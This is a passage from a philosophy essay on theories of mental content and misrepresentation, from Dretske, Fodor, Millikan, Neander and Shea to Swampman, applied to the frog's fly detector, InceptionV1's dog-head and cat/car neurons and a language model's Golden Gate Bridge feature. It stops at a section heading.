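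This would improve on Ogden and Richards by limiting which past occasions count. Fodor objected that a fox would also have set off the state during the lessons if one had come by, so even then the state guaranteed only that a dog or a fox was present. The proposal does little to explain the frog's case anyway, because Lettvin and colleagues describe what the frog's eye picks out as "genetically built in".

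Dretske then turned to functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) surveys his theory and several others that derive content from functions, an approach called teleosemantics. Most of these theories take a part's function to be whatever earlier parts of that type did that led natural selection to preserve them. The heart's function, for example, is to pump blood, because natural selection preserved hearts for doing that. A part can have a function it fails to perform, as a diseased heart does when it can't pump.

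Dretske's 1986 version has two parts:

1. R indicates C if C obtains and, given the right background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1.
2. R represents C if R has the function of indicating C.

A state can fail to indicate what it is supposed to, and Dretske identified that failure with misrepresentation.

He saw a difficulty himself. Certain ocean bacteria avoid oxygen using tiny internal magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This is a mistake if the magnets are supposed to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if they are supposed to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection favoured the magnets for doing both, since they guide the bacteria to the sediment by aligning with the field. Similarly, R has helped frogs find flies by responding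 to small dark moving things, and it has responded to those through the retina.

To fix this, Dretske required that the creature be able to learn any number of new signs of the same thing. Suppose a dog learns that a gong, a rattling bowl and an open cupboard all mean dinner, and could go on learning others. No fixed list of sounds and sights would cover everything that could come to trigger its state, so the best candidate for the content is dinner. A frog with one built-in way of detecting flies doesn't meet this requirement, so on this version R has no determinate content.

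The strongest objection is that the requirement rules out all innate perception. A newborn animal that sees a wall as a solid thing in front of it would represent nothing determinate until it had learned other signs of walls. By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a condition of content, except for the kind of content that explains behaviour. This allows for innate perception again, but leaves him without an answer to the distance problem when perception is innate. He had still found a source of error that doesn't depend on an observer, and most of his successors kept it.

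### Fodor: which causes depend on which

Fodor wanted a theory that made no use of functions. Lancaster University's *Fodor*, a set of notes on his work, explains that he used the word "robustness" for the fact that a thought can mean cow even though things other than cows sometimes cause it. His explanation was that the other causes depend on the cows. On a dark night a horse can make someone think of a cow, but only because cows make people think of cows. If cows lost that power, horses would lose it too, whereas cows would keep theirs even if nobody ever mistook a horse for one. For R to mean "fly", three things must be true:

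1. It is a law that flies cause R.
2. Some other things also cause R.
3. Each of those other causal links depends on the link from flies to R, and the link from flies to R doesn't depend on any of them.

Fodor called this relation asymmetric dependence. His condition concerns which causal laws would survive if others failed. By that test, neither the link from flies to R nor the link from pellets to R depends on the other, even though pellets set off R only because they look like flies. If all flies turned white, they would no longer set off R, since light-coloured objects hardly affect the convexity detectors, but pellets still would. If the pellets were white instead, flies would still set it off. Both links would disappear if the frog lost its sensitivity to small dark moving things. Fodor's condition therefore favours "small dark moving thing" as the content of R, which means that a frog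 that snaps at a pellet has not misrepresented it.

The theory solves Fodor's version of the grain problem by considering hypothetical cases. Even if every small dark moving thing in the pond is a fly, we can ask what would happen if some were not. This adds to Ogden and Richards's account, which relied only on actual recurrences.

Fodor's theory has more trouble explaining why R refers to a distant object rather than to the pattern on the retina. If an experimenter projects the right pattern onto the retina with no object present, R still occurs. If the frog stops responding to the pattern, objects no longer cause R. The link from objects therefore depends on the link from the retinal pattern, which implies that R refers to the pattern. Fodor's reply works well for people. Someone can recognise a cow by its shape, its smell, its moo or a neighbour's report, and would still think of cows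 if any one of these signs stopped working, so the link from cows doesn't depend on any particular pattern of stimulation. A frog has far fewer ways to detect a fly, so Fodor's reply helps no more in its case than Dretske's did.

Critics also complain that the theory begs the question. Horses can cause the thought only because cows can, and the obvious explanation is that the thought already means cow. Fodor could answer that he only has to state this dependence without mentioning meaning, not explain how it arose. That answer is fair if he aims to give a sufficient condition for content. In the frog's case, we can also work out the dependences from what Lettvin and colleagues found, without first deciding what R means.

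### Millikan: the conditions for a successful catch

Ruth Millikan started instead with the system that uses the representation. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving saves them when there is danger nearby and wastes energy when there isn't, so on Millikan's theory the splash means that there is danger here and now. In her terms, the beaver that splashes is the producer and the beavers that dive are the consumers. Papineau makes the same point about monkeys' alarm calls in *Teleosemantics* (2016), arguing that the behaviour of the monkeys that hear a call determines its truth conditions.

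Within the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that controls the tongue is the consumer. Millikan's condition, stated for R, is roughly this:

1. Selection or learning has adapted the producer and the consumer to work together.
2. R belongs to a family of related states, which differ in this case only in time and place.
3. A rule pairs each member of the family with a condition in the world. When consumers succeeded in the past in the way that explains why they still exist, the paired condition held, and this helps to explain their success.

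R's content is the condition that the rule pairs with it. The consumer's function is to feed the frog, and in the past it did so when R coincided with food within reach of the tongue. R therefore means that there is frog food at a certain place and time. The food has to be there only often enough for the mechanism to benefit the frog overall, whereas Dretske's probability of 1 would require it to be there every time.

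On Millikan's theory, the detector is in error when it responds to a pellet, because catching a pellet never fed a frog. Retinal patterns and reflected light never fed one either, so she has an answer to the distance problem that covers innate states. She also has an answer on grain, since it mattered to the frog only that the fly was food, not which order of insects it belonged to. Her theory bases content on the biological associations of "adapted to", which Ogden and Richards had asked readers to disregard. More recently, Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* extends her approach to the lists of numbers that stand in for words, and concludes that they describe the contexts in which the words appear.

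The most persistent objection is that the theory makes contents far too specific. An infected fly won't do the frog much good, and a crow near the fly may eat the frog. The catches that explain why frogs have this mechanism were of healthy flies with no hungry crow nearby. Karen Neander argued that Millikan must therefore include both the fly's health and the crow's absence in the content. Sufficient oxygen in the air, for example, is easier to exclude because it is present whether or not R occurs, but the absence of infection may vary from fly to fly.

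Millikan replied that the producer also limits the content. R could mean "uninfected food" only if the visual system were sensitive to something that carried information about infection, and it isn't. Manolo Martínez disputes this, arguing that producers can generally detect such specific conditions in the sense of "detect" that Millikan needs. In 2016, Papineau tried a different solution, considering only what the consumer does by itself, which he took to be catching flying insects. Bergman asks why the consumer's task should be catching flying insects rather than non-poisonous ones, since the frog has no other system for avoiding poison.

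Paul Pietroski's objection to Millikan's theory uses an imaginary species of colour-blind creatures, the kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to take them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf that way, although the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would join a crowd of them around a red flag. Millikan accepts the result. She argues that a state needn't represent what causes it. Otherwise a tortoise could never represent its food as food, since nobody can see that a thing is nutritious. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see something red.

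Price's defence depends on the assumption that content exists to make behaviour look reasonable. Scientists who study vision, however, mostly want to know how the brain uses light to represent objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on their standard account, vision represents surface features before it represents the properties that matter for survival. *How Frogs See the World* (2012) therefore proposes testing Millikan's theory empirically instead of relying on intuitions about what frogs see.

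### Neander: what the eye was supposed to respond to

Neander's own theory fits the vision scientists' account better. She starts with what can cause the state, and then uses natural selection to choose among the causes. A visual state R represents C, and not some nearer cause such as reflected light, if two conditions hold:

1. Natural selection favoured the visual system for producing R in response to C.
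2. If selection also favoured it for responding to the nearer cause, this was because responding to the nearer cause was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

A visual system can't respond to nutritional value, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had. The frog's ancestors responded to something small, dark and moving, so that is what R represents. The same reasoning excludes infections and crows without an extra condition, and it implies that the kimu represent red.

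On this theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no mistake about what it sees. Neander regards this as an advantage, because the frog's eye is working as it should. People with healthy brains often reach false conclusions, but she attributes that to learning and inference, which the frog's response to moving specks doesn't involve. R can still be false. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, which are neither small nor insect-like.

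The critics concentrate on the second condition, which has to rule out the retinal stimulus as the content. Price and Marc Artiga question whether it is consistent with the rest of the theory. The frog responds to light as a means of responding to objects, but it also responds to objects as a means of getting food. If this relation of means to ends moves the content from light to objects, something has to stop it from moving the content on to food. Neander can answer that her first condition does this, because food as such never caused R. Peter Schulte thinks the two conditions are consistent but give the wrong contents in some cases, perhaps including smell, and he has proposed an amended version.

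Her theory is narrower than Millikan's. It covers perception, but it can't fully explain thoughts such as the thought of tomorrow, because future events don't cause present thoughts.

Bergman uses Neander's terms for the two sides. "Low" contents stay close to what triggers R, and "high" contents stay close to what makes snapping worthwhile. Following Martínez, he observes that each side maximises something different. Suppose R occurs 100 times. A trick of the light causes 2 of these occurrences, inedible objects cause 28, and food causes 70. Five of the 70 food items carry an infection that cancels their benefit, and each of the other 65 gives the frog 10 units of energy.

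| If R means | How often R is true | Average gain when R is true |
|---|---|---|
| a pattern on the retina | 100 of 100 | 6.5 |
| a small dark moving thing | 98 of 100 | 6.6 |
| food | 70 of 100 | 9.3 |
| uninfected food | 65 of 100 | 10.0 |

If we choose the content that makes R true most often, we get one about the retina, whereas choosing the content with the greatest benefit when R is true gives us uninfected food, and adding conditions about crows would give us something more specific still. No one wants either result. Neander and Millikan each need an extra principle to reach a sensible content, and their critics attack these principles.

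*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that many theories of mental content rely on information, use, or both, and that researchers commonly interpret a neural network's units by the information they carry. For the frog, information alone favours the low end of the table.

### Shea: relations that explain success at a task

Nicholas Shea's theory, from 2018, asks which relations between inner states and the world explain how a system succeeds at what it does. The system must meet three requirements:

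1. It produces some outcome robustly, in response to different inputs and in different conditions.
2. Natural selection, learning or the outcome's past contribution to the system's own survival has stabilised the outcome. Deliberate design can take the place of this history.
3. The system produces the outcome by means of inner states that stand in usable relations to the world. A state may correlate with some condition, or a set of states may mirror the structure of something outside.

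If a state's correlations explain how the system achieves the outcome, the state's content is the condition whose correlation with it explains this most directly.

The frog meets the first requirement because it aims at prey in many positions, and Lettvin and colleagues found that its convexity detectors respond in much the same way when the light is some 300 times dimmer. Evolution meets the second, and the third holds because R correlates with prey. R also correlates with small dark moving things, but that correlation explains how the frog feeds itself only because such things are often edible. R's correlation with food explains it more directly. Shea's condition therefore ranks food or flies above small dark moving things, and all of these above the retina. It is less clear whether it ranks food above flies, because "it caught a fly" and "it caught some food" seem to explain the frog's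 success about equally directly.

Ogden and Richards had many recurrent contexts and no way to choose among them. Shea adds a reason to count one correlation and ignore another, which is the system's task, provided that we know what the task is. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of people who see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responds in the same way to faces and outlets, the information it carries favours the content "face or outlet". But if its task is to identify other people, responding to an outlet is a mistake. Baker and colleagues warn that a lot depends on how one describes the task. A rat that has to get through a maze can ignore the texture of the walls, but for a rat that has to find food, a rough wall may be a way to climb out.

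Shea answers that the system's history or design must have given it the task, whatever the researcher is studying. Critics find his requirements too easy to meet. A plant that closes its flowers in response to changes in both temperature and light already counts as minimally robust, and Michael Rescorla and others doubt that systems this simple belong in the same class as animals that perceive. The best reply is that robustness is only one of the three requirements, and that inner states must also help to explain the system's success to count as representations. How much they help is disputed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Shea may also inherit Millikan's problem of overly specific contents.

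Despite these difficulties, the theory is unusually flexible. It doesn't require a sharp boundary between producer and consumer, so it can apply to systems whose parts all affect one another. On the theory, functions can also come from learning or design, so they could come from training.

### A frog with no ancestors

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, the atoms there form an exact copy of a living frog. The copy's convexity detectors respond to a passing fly, and it catches the fly. The copy has no ancestors, so on Millikan's and Neander's theories its detectors have no function and represent nothing. Donald Davidson told the original story in 1987 about a copy of himself, the Swampman, who would greet Davidson's friends and seem to talk philosophy with them. If content requires the right history, Swampman has no beliefs.

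The objection applies to nearly everyone in this debate. According to *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2023), an overwhelming majority of those who base content on function also base function on history. The objection would also count against the contextual theory, since a copy of Ogden and Richards's dog would never have heard a gong. It doesn't apply to Fodor's theory, because the copy has the same causal dependences as the original.

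Millikan and Neander reply that our intuition that Swampman has beliefs is mistaken. In 1700 people could easily imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but they were imagining something impossible, because water's hidden nature is to be H₂O. In the same way, they argue, the hidden nature of a belief is a matter of its history, so Swampman only seems to have beliefs. Papineau offers a milder defence, that teleosemantics is a claim about what representations are in the actual world, which contains no Swampmen. Schulte objects that anyone who admits that Swampman could have beliefs can no longer claim to have explained what beliefs consist in.

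A more practical worry remains after both replies. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, argues that an account of content must also analyse the present properties that make a system intentional. He asks whether theories that appeal to past selection confuse an explanation of how the system evolved with an explanation of how it works now. A biologist who dissected the frog and its copy would find no difference, and could predict the behaviour of both equally well.

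Some philosophers have therefore removed history from the notion of function. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. The copy's R would then represent prey at once, because carrying information about prey would help the copy to survive. Critics have attacked this theory of function heavily. Shea still requires a history, but it need not be evolutionary, because a system's own past survival can also stabilise its behaviour. Landau and Keren regard this as a useful response because it relaxes the demand for an evolutionary history. On Shea's view, the copy would have no content when it caught its first fly but could acquire some once a few meals had kept it alive.

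### Living with several contents

Philosophers still disagree about the content of the frog's representation, R. Nicholas Agar has proposed "small dark moving frog food", which includes every property that contributed to selection. Martínez prefers the natural kind that explains why those properties go together, which would make R mean something like "fly". Withrington (2024), in *Frogs recognize prey*, offers a "causal-behavioral" version of teleosemantics. In the discussion that followed Gualtiero's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, one philosopher was drawn to the view that no natural relation ever yields determinate content, but also to the view that philosophical theories generally fail and theories of content do no worse than the rest.

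Bergman thinks the long disagreement has a simpler explanation, which is that R's content is indeterminate and the theories that imply this are right. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* defines the indeterminacy problem as a theory allowing several contents where science and common sense allow only one. Bergman is in effect claiming that the frog isn't such a case, because neither scientists nor anyone else agrees on which content a good theory should give. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because people can disagree for decades about a question that has a definite answer, and Neander and Millikan disagree partly because they want content to explain different things.

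Bergman (2024) has a stronger case for treating indeterminacy as harmless. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, he calls the set of contents that a theory allows for a state its indeterminacy profile. For R, the profile might contain "small dark moving thing", "fly" and "food". It excludes many other contents, including "pellet", since responding to pellets as such never helped a frog. The frog can also still be wrong. R is true on all three contents when a healthy fly sets it off, and false on all three when a damaged frog goes for the experimenter's hand. The only cases in which there is no fact about whether the frog is wrong are those in between, such as the beetle and the pellet.

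Bergman originally compared this indeterminacy to vagueness, which doesn't make a word such as "tall" meaningless. By 2024 he had concluded that the two are probably different phenomena. He now argues that indeterminate contents can do what we want contents to do, including setting standards of correctness and making sense of behaviour. *From indeterminacy to normativity* (2025) is more radical and describes indeterminacy as a "generative feature", an open space in which shared assumptions settle through practice.

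Bergman argues that we can accept indeterminate content in the frog without accepting it in human thought, because a person's beliefs take part in inferences and R doesn't. Even if nothing decides between "fly" and "food" for the frog, someone who believes that there is a fly in her soup will conclude that there is an insect in it, deny that the fly is food, and change her mind if the thing turns out to be a peppercorn. Each of these steps excludes a candidate that the frog's single response leaves open. In 1998 Papineau similarly doubted that any creature without beliefs and desires has determinate contents, though he had abandoned this view by 2016. If Bergman is right, how determinate a state's content is depends a good deal on how many different ways the rest of the system uses that state.

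## A dog-head detector in an image classifier

An artificial network learns its features from examples, much as Ogden and Richards's dog learned its response to the gong, whereas a frog inherits its fly detector. InceptionV1, the image classifier whose neurons Olah and colleagues studied, learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people had sorted into categories. Training produced neurons that respond to dog heads, though nobody programmed InceptionV1 to detect them. The contextual theory should therefore suit these neurons better than it suits the frog.

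### Two ways to apply the contextual theory

Ogden and Richards wrote about animals and people, but their text allows two ways of applying their theory to a network. In the more obvious one, the photograph is the sign, and training photographs correspond to past dinners. The weights correspond to engrams because they are the traces those photographs left. The neuron's activation is the interpretation, since it is the event that a new photograph produces as a result of the earlier ones.

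The external context is then the group of things that occurred together in training: an animal in front of a camera, a pattern of pixels, and the category name that someone gave the photograph. A new photograph supplies the pixels, and the referent is whatever completes the context, which could be the animal or the category name. The two usually match, but if an annotator labels a photograph of a coyote "German shepherd", a dog-head activation is false if it refers to the animal and true if it refers to the name. The case for the name is strong, because the training program compared the network's answers only with the names.

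Ogden and Richards also say that a sign can be a process inside the organism. The activation itself can therefore be the sign, and the later layers' response to it would be the interpretation, like the dog's response to the gong. The activation would then refer to something that has regularly accompanied it. The candidates again include the animal and the category name, but also the activations of other neurons that respond to ears, eyes and fur.

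What counts as evidence depends on whether the photograph or the activation is the sign. If the photograph is the sign, we find out what the activation refers to by looking at what has caused similar activations. If the activation is the sign, we also have to examine the later layers, as Millikan examined the consumer of the frog's signal. Williams and colleagues similarly ask whether the content of a direction in activation space depends on inputs, outputs, training examples or other representations.

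### What the circuits research found

Classifying ImageNet images requires telling apart about a hundred kinds of dog, so Olah and colleagues weren't surprised to find many neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to parts of dogs. In one group of connected neurons spanning four layers, some respond to dog heads facing left and others to heads facing right. The two sets inhibit each other, and neurons in a later layer respond to both. Some of the intermediate neurons respond to a head attached to a neck, but only when the head is on the correct side. The researchers hadn't expected anything so orderly, because a network could detect dog heads from eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

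The researchers tested their labels most thoroughly on the curve detectors, neurons in an earlier layer that respond to curves at a particular angle. Four of their tests examined what activates these neurons. In feature visualization, a program repeatedly adjusted an image to raise a neuron's activation, and this reliably produced curves. The photographs that strongly activated the neurons contained curves at the expected angle. Artificial curves activated them too, but straight lines and sharp corners did not activate them strongly. When the researchers gradually rotated a photograph, one detector's activation fell as the activation of the detector for the next angle rose.

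Three further tests concern the neurons' connections. The incoming weights formed a recognisable method of detecting curves, and the outgoing weights led to neurons for circles, spirals and other curved shapes. The researchers also set the weights by hand to carry out the same method, and the result behaved much like the original. These tests give strong evidence that curves cause the activation and that later neurons use it as a sign of curves, though Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some other, rare stimulus might also activate the neurons. Photographs alone would have been a poor guide, because many of those that most strongly activate one of the curve detectors show clocks.

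The published evidence on dog heads is more limited. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk from 2020, asks whether neuron 4b:409 detects dog heads, snouts or a kind of fur that occurs only on heads. The photographs that activate it don't settle this. Feature visualization produced a snout, eyes and fur arranged as they are in a head, so Olah preferred "dog head". The talk also reports that the network misclassified animals facing right after researchers removed its detector for right-facing heads and necks. So there is good evidence that 4b:409 responds to more than a snout or a texture, and that later layers use the right-facing detector. But a fox's head has a snout, eyes and fur in much the same arrangement, so "dog or fox head" remains possible for 4b:409.

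Landau and Keren argue that resemblance between networks can't determine a feature's content, because two networks can resemble each other closely and both respond to foxes. Olah and colleagues did find curve detectors in four different architectures, and they suspected that similar features form in most networks. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that large networks come to resemble one another because they all approximate the same reality. If so, a feature that many networks share would be more likely to stand for a real kind of thing, such as dogs. According to Landau and Keren, however, Gröger and colleagues proved in 2026 that chance correlations become more numerous as networks grow. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported resemblances disappeared, although some local ones remained.

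### Nine hundred dogs and sixty foxes

Suppose a dog-head neuron is strongly active on 1,000 training photographs. Of these, 900 show dogs, 60 show foxes and 40 show other things, such as teddy bears. The label "dog" fits 90% of the photographs, and "dog or fox" fits 96%. If the photograph is the sign, the contextual theory gives no reason to prefer the narrower label, because both dogs and foxes have caused strong activations.

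Whether the dog-head neuron's response to the 60 fox photographs is a mistake depends on how its activation affects the network's answer. The "fox" label that ImageNet's annotators gave the photographs doesn't settle this, because it categorizes the photograph, and a neuron can respond correctly to a photograph of a fox. A neuron for eyes, for example, should respond to one.

Suppose the network has only three possible answers, "dog", "fox" and "boat", and the dog-head neuron connects directly to all of them. Each answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to the power of that score. For a photograph of a dog, the rest of the network contributes scores of 3 for "dog", 1 for "fox" and 0 for "boat". For a photograph of a fox, it contributes 1, 3 and 0. The neuron has an activation of 1 in both cases. The table compares two possible sets of weights from the neuron to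 the answers.

| Weights to "dog", "fox", "boat" | Photograph | Probability of the right answer without the neuron | Probability with it | Effect of training on the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, −1, 0 | dog | 84% | 99% | raises it |
| +2, −1, 0 | fox | 84% | 26% | lowers it |
| +2, +2, 0 | dog | 84% | 88% | raises it |
| +2, +2, 0 | fox | 84% | 88% | raises it |

The last column follows from the way training works. For each photograph, the training program imposes a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct category. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how the penalty would change if a given quantity in the network were slightly larger, and adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty. For the neuron's activation, the rate of change is

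Σ (p_k − y_k) w_k

where p_k is the probability of answer k, y_k is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, and w_k is the neuron's weight to that answer. On the fox photograph, with a weight of −1 to "fox", this comes to 0.705 × 2 + (0.260 − 1) × (−1) = 2.15. A higher activation would increase the penalty, so training lowers it. With a weight of +2 to "fox", the rate is about −0.01, so training raises the activation very slightly.

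Both sets of weights are compatible with the same 1,000 activations, so frequency alone can't determine whether "dog" or "dog or fox" is the better label. The categories and the outgoing weights together can. If the weight to "fox" is negative, the activations on foxes push the network towards the wrong answer, and training works against them. They are therefore errors, and "dog" is the better label. If the weight is positive, the same activations help the network to exclude "boat", and other neurons distinguish the foxes from the dogs. In that case "dog or fox" is the better label, and all 60 activations on foxes are correct.

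A neuron that responds to foxes by mistake can remain after training because, like the frog's detector, it does more good than harm. If all the photographs were like those in the table, the neuron with the negative weight would reduce the total penalty by about 140 on the 900 dogs and increase it by about 70 on the 60 foxes. Training can't easily remove the errors, since many of the weights that make the neuron respond to a fox's snout also make it respond to a dog's.

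The calculation depends on how the annotators labeled the images. If they had labeled the 60 foxes "dog", training would have raised the activation on foxes, and responding to them would have counted as a success. The method can separate "dog" from "dog or fox", but not from "whatever the annotators called a dog". One could reply that the annotators were trying to pick out dogs, so their labels tie the standard to the animals themselves. In that case, what counts as an error for the neuron depends on what people intended.

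The real InceptionV1 also has no "dog" class, only a separate class for each breed, and several layers lie between the dog-head neurons and those classes. To repeat the test, a researcher would have to trace how an activation affects the scores for every breed and for foxes. If it raised the breed scores and lowered the fox scores, "dog" would be a good label even though no class had that name. But "one of the breeds in ImageNet" would fit equally well, and nothing in the training would favour one label over the other.

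### Does training give a neuron a function?

The fox calculation depends on the assumption that a response is an error if training works against it. That holds only if training gives neurons functions, as natural selection gives them to hearts. The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* compares training to natural selection in this way. Training may have optimised a direction in activation space to respond to horses, and that remains its function when it responds to a cow. Researchers would then have to study what training selected for as well as what the finished network does.

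In one respect, gradient descent makes functions easier to identify than natural selection does. Selection acts on whole animals, so biologists have to infer which effects of a part mattered. Gradient descent calculates a separate adjustment for every weight, and someone who kept the training records could check how images of dogs and foxes contributed to each adjustment.

Natural selection works on populations whose members reproduce, whereas gradient descent repeatedly changes a single network. This difference matters less than it may seem, because Millikan and Shea both allow functions to come from learning as well as from natural selection. It is harder to say which of a neuron's responses training selected. If the response to teddy bears never affected the penalty much, it might be a by-product, like the thumping noise a heart makes.

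Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, reject this approach. They argue that a system's history lies outside the system and plays no causal role in it now, so only an observer who knows the history can say what a state is supposed to indicate. They require instead that the system itself be able to discover its mistakes. Someone who takes a rope for a snake assumes that the thing could move and bite, and can find out that it can't. To show how this might work, they simulated a small network with units for salt and sugar. If the salt unit is active and a taste turns out not to be salty, separate error units become active and inhibit the salt unit.

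Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya think a network that only passes activity forward from input to answer can't do this. Suppose such a network has learned to recognise old faces by their wrinkles, and it classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old. They say it has made no mistake from its own perspective, because it correctly indicated that wrinkles were present. They would presumably say the same of the dog-head neuron and the fox.

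Their requirement is stricter than that of Ogden and Richards, for whom an expectation can be false even if nobody finds out. It would also exclude any animal that kept snapping at pellets without ever learning better. But it does identify a real difference between the classifier and the dog that hears the gong. The dog finds no dinner when it arrives in the dining room, whereas InceptionV1 gets no feedback after training and can misclassify the same fox indefinitely. During training, a program did compare the network's answers with the categories and change the weights. Whether the network ever discovered a mistake depends on whether we count that program as part of it.

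A commenter on the dialogue raises a different objection. When we call a perception mistaken, the commenter doubts that we are talking about how it relates to the process that optimised it for some purpose. People can be wrong about whether they are looking at a star or a comet, even if the difference never affected their ancestors' survival. This is a good objection to theories that rely on evolution alone, but it has less force here because training penalised InceptionV1 for confusing the categories in question.

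The handwritten curve detectors are a real counterpart to Swampman. Olah reports that a small computer program set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. No training shaped those weights, yet the neurons respond to curves much as the originals do. If functions came only from training, the copies would represent nothing. Shea's theory gives a more plausible result because it allows deliberate design to replace history.

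So it is reasonable to say that training gives some neurons functions in the sense Millikan and Shea need. Training provides a reason to count a response to a fox as an error, and that reason is independent of the researcher who later inspects the neuron, though it still depends on the people who chose the categories and sorted the photographs.

### Fur and grass

Even if a neuron has a function, its label may name the wrong property. Olah and colleagues describe a sceptical literature suggesting that classifiers rely mainly on texture, local structure or patterns that people can't perceive. In a well-known experiment, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combined the outline of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People tended to classify this picture as a cat, while classifiers trained on ImageNet tended to classify it as an elephant.

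Suppose 985 of the dog-head neuron's 1,000 photographs show a certain kind of fur: all the dogs, all the foxes and 25 of the other things. "Fur" then fits better than "dog or fox". A researcher could test which label is right with two new pictures, one of a sheet of fur with no animal in it and one of a bald plastic dog's head. If the neuron responds to the sheet and not to the plastic head, the fur causes the activation. For neuron 4b:409, feature visualization provided some evidence against the fur explanation, but that result doesn't apply to every neuron with a similar label.

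Whether a response to fur makes the label "dog" wrong depends on the theory of content. On Neander's theory the neuron represents fur, because the neuron can respond to fur. On Shea's theory it can still represent dogs. Responding to fur helped the network name the animals in its training photographs correctly because fur went with dogs, so the correlation with dogs explains the network's success more directly. The neuron's response to the sheet of fur is then a mistake. Re-examining the training won't decide between the two theories, because fur and dogs nearly always occurred together in the photographs.

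Backgrounds raise a harder problem for Shea. Suppose people often photograph their dogs on lawns, and training produces a neuron that responds to short grass and raises the score for "dog". This usually helps in the training photographs because grass correlates with dogs. The reasoning that applied to fur would then imply that the neuron represents dogs, even though it responds only to grass.

Most people would reject that label, and a defender of Shea's theory can sometimes reject it too. If the neuron also raises the scores for "golf ball" and "lawnmower", its correlation with grass explains more of the network's success than its correlation with dogs. But if it affects only the score for "dog", the theory still seems to support "dog". The label would then mislead in practice, whatever its philosophical merits, because someone who relied on it would expect the neuron to respond to a dog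 on a sofa.

### The neuron for cats and cars

The disjunction problem takes a different form in 4e:55, an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization produces cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The cars don't activate the neuron by looking like cats, so calling them errors and the cats successes would be arbitrary. The neuron might have the disjunctive content "cat or car", two separate contents, or no content of its own.

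A neuron that combines several cases need not have an odd content. The later dog-head neurons respond to heads facing left and heads facing right, and "dog head" covers both. The later layers can treat these cases alike because a beagle requires the same answer whichever way it faces. Neuron 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars. "Cat or car" would be the right label for it if the later layers did the same thing whenever it was active, but they probably don't, since the network has to give different answers for cats and cars.

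Olah and colleagues found a related case in InceptionV1, where one layer contains a neuron for cars that responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no separate car neuron and spreads the information about cars across several neurons that mainly respond to dogs, an arrangement called superposition. Later layers can separate dogs from cars as long as the two seldom appear together.

A small invented network shows what this would mean for a shared neuron's content. Neuron A is active for both cats and cars, B for cats and C for cars. In the next layer, a cat neuron computes ReLU(A + B − C − 1), and a car neuron computes ReLU(A + C − B − 1).

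| Input | A | B | C | Cat neuron | Car neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| an experimenter activates A alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network cannot recognise cats or cars without A. If A were 0 on a photograph of a cat, the cat neuron would compute 0 + 1 − 0 − 1 and stay at zero. But A alone has no effect on either of the later neurons. It has no content of its own, just as the letter "c" helps to spell both "cat" and "car" but means neither. The combination of A and B represents cats, and the combination of A and C represents cars.

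The two versions of the contextual theory give different results. If the photograph is the sign, A's activation refers to cats or cars, because both have caused activations like it. If the activation is the sign, A can be one of several signs that the later layers interpret together, as the beliefs about the flame and the powder factory together led to a third. The second result fits the invented network better because it takes account of what the later layers do.

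One could say instead that A has two contents and that its neighbours determine which one applies. This predicts the same behaviour as saying that A has no content and each combination has one, so the disagreement is mostly about which parts of the network to count as vehicles. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts, and suggest choosing the division that best serves the explanation. The combinations are more useful than A alone for predicting the network's answers.

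If A instead meant "cat or car", activating A alone should make the later layers favour cats and cars over everything else. A researcher could test this on 4e:55 by raising its activation while leaving the other neurons in its layer unchanged. If the scores for cats and cars rose together, that would support the disjunctive label. If they rose only when the right neighbours were also active, the label would apply to those combinations of neurons.

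## The Golden Gate Bridge feature in a language model

InceptionV1 learned from photographs that people had sorted into categories, but a language model learns mostly from unsorted text. The training program divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting each token from the ones before it. Although nobody tells the model at this stage what a passage is about, some of the features that form respond to particular people and places. The best known is labeled "Golden Gate Bridge".

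Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, reported finding the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the AI company Anthropic had released that March. They trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units, on the activations of a layer halfway through the model. The bridge feature is a unit in the largest autoencoder. The autoencoders reproduced the layer's activations only approximately, explaining at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the units in the largest autoencoder never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

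### What activates the feature

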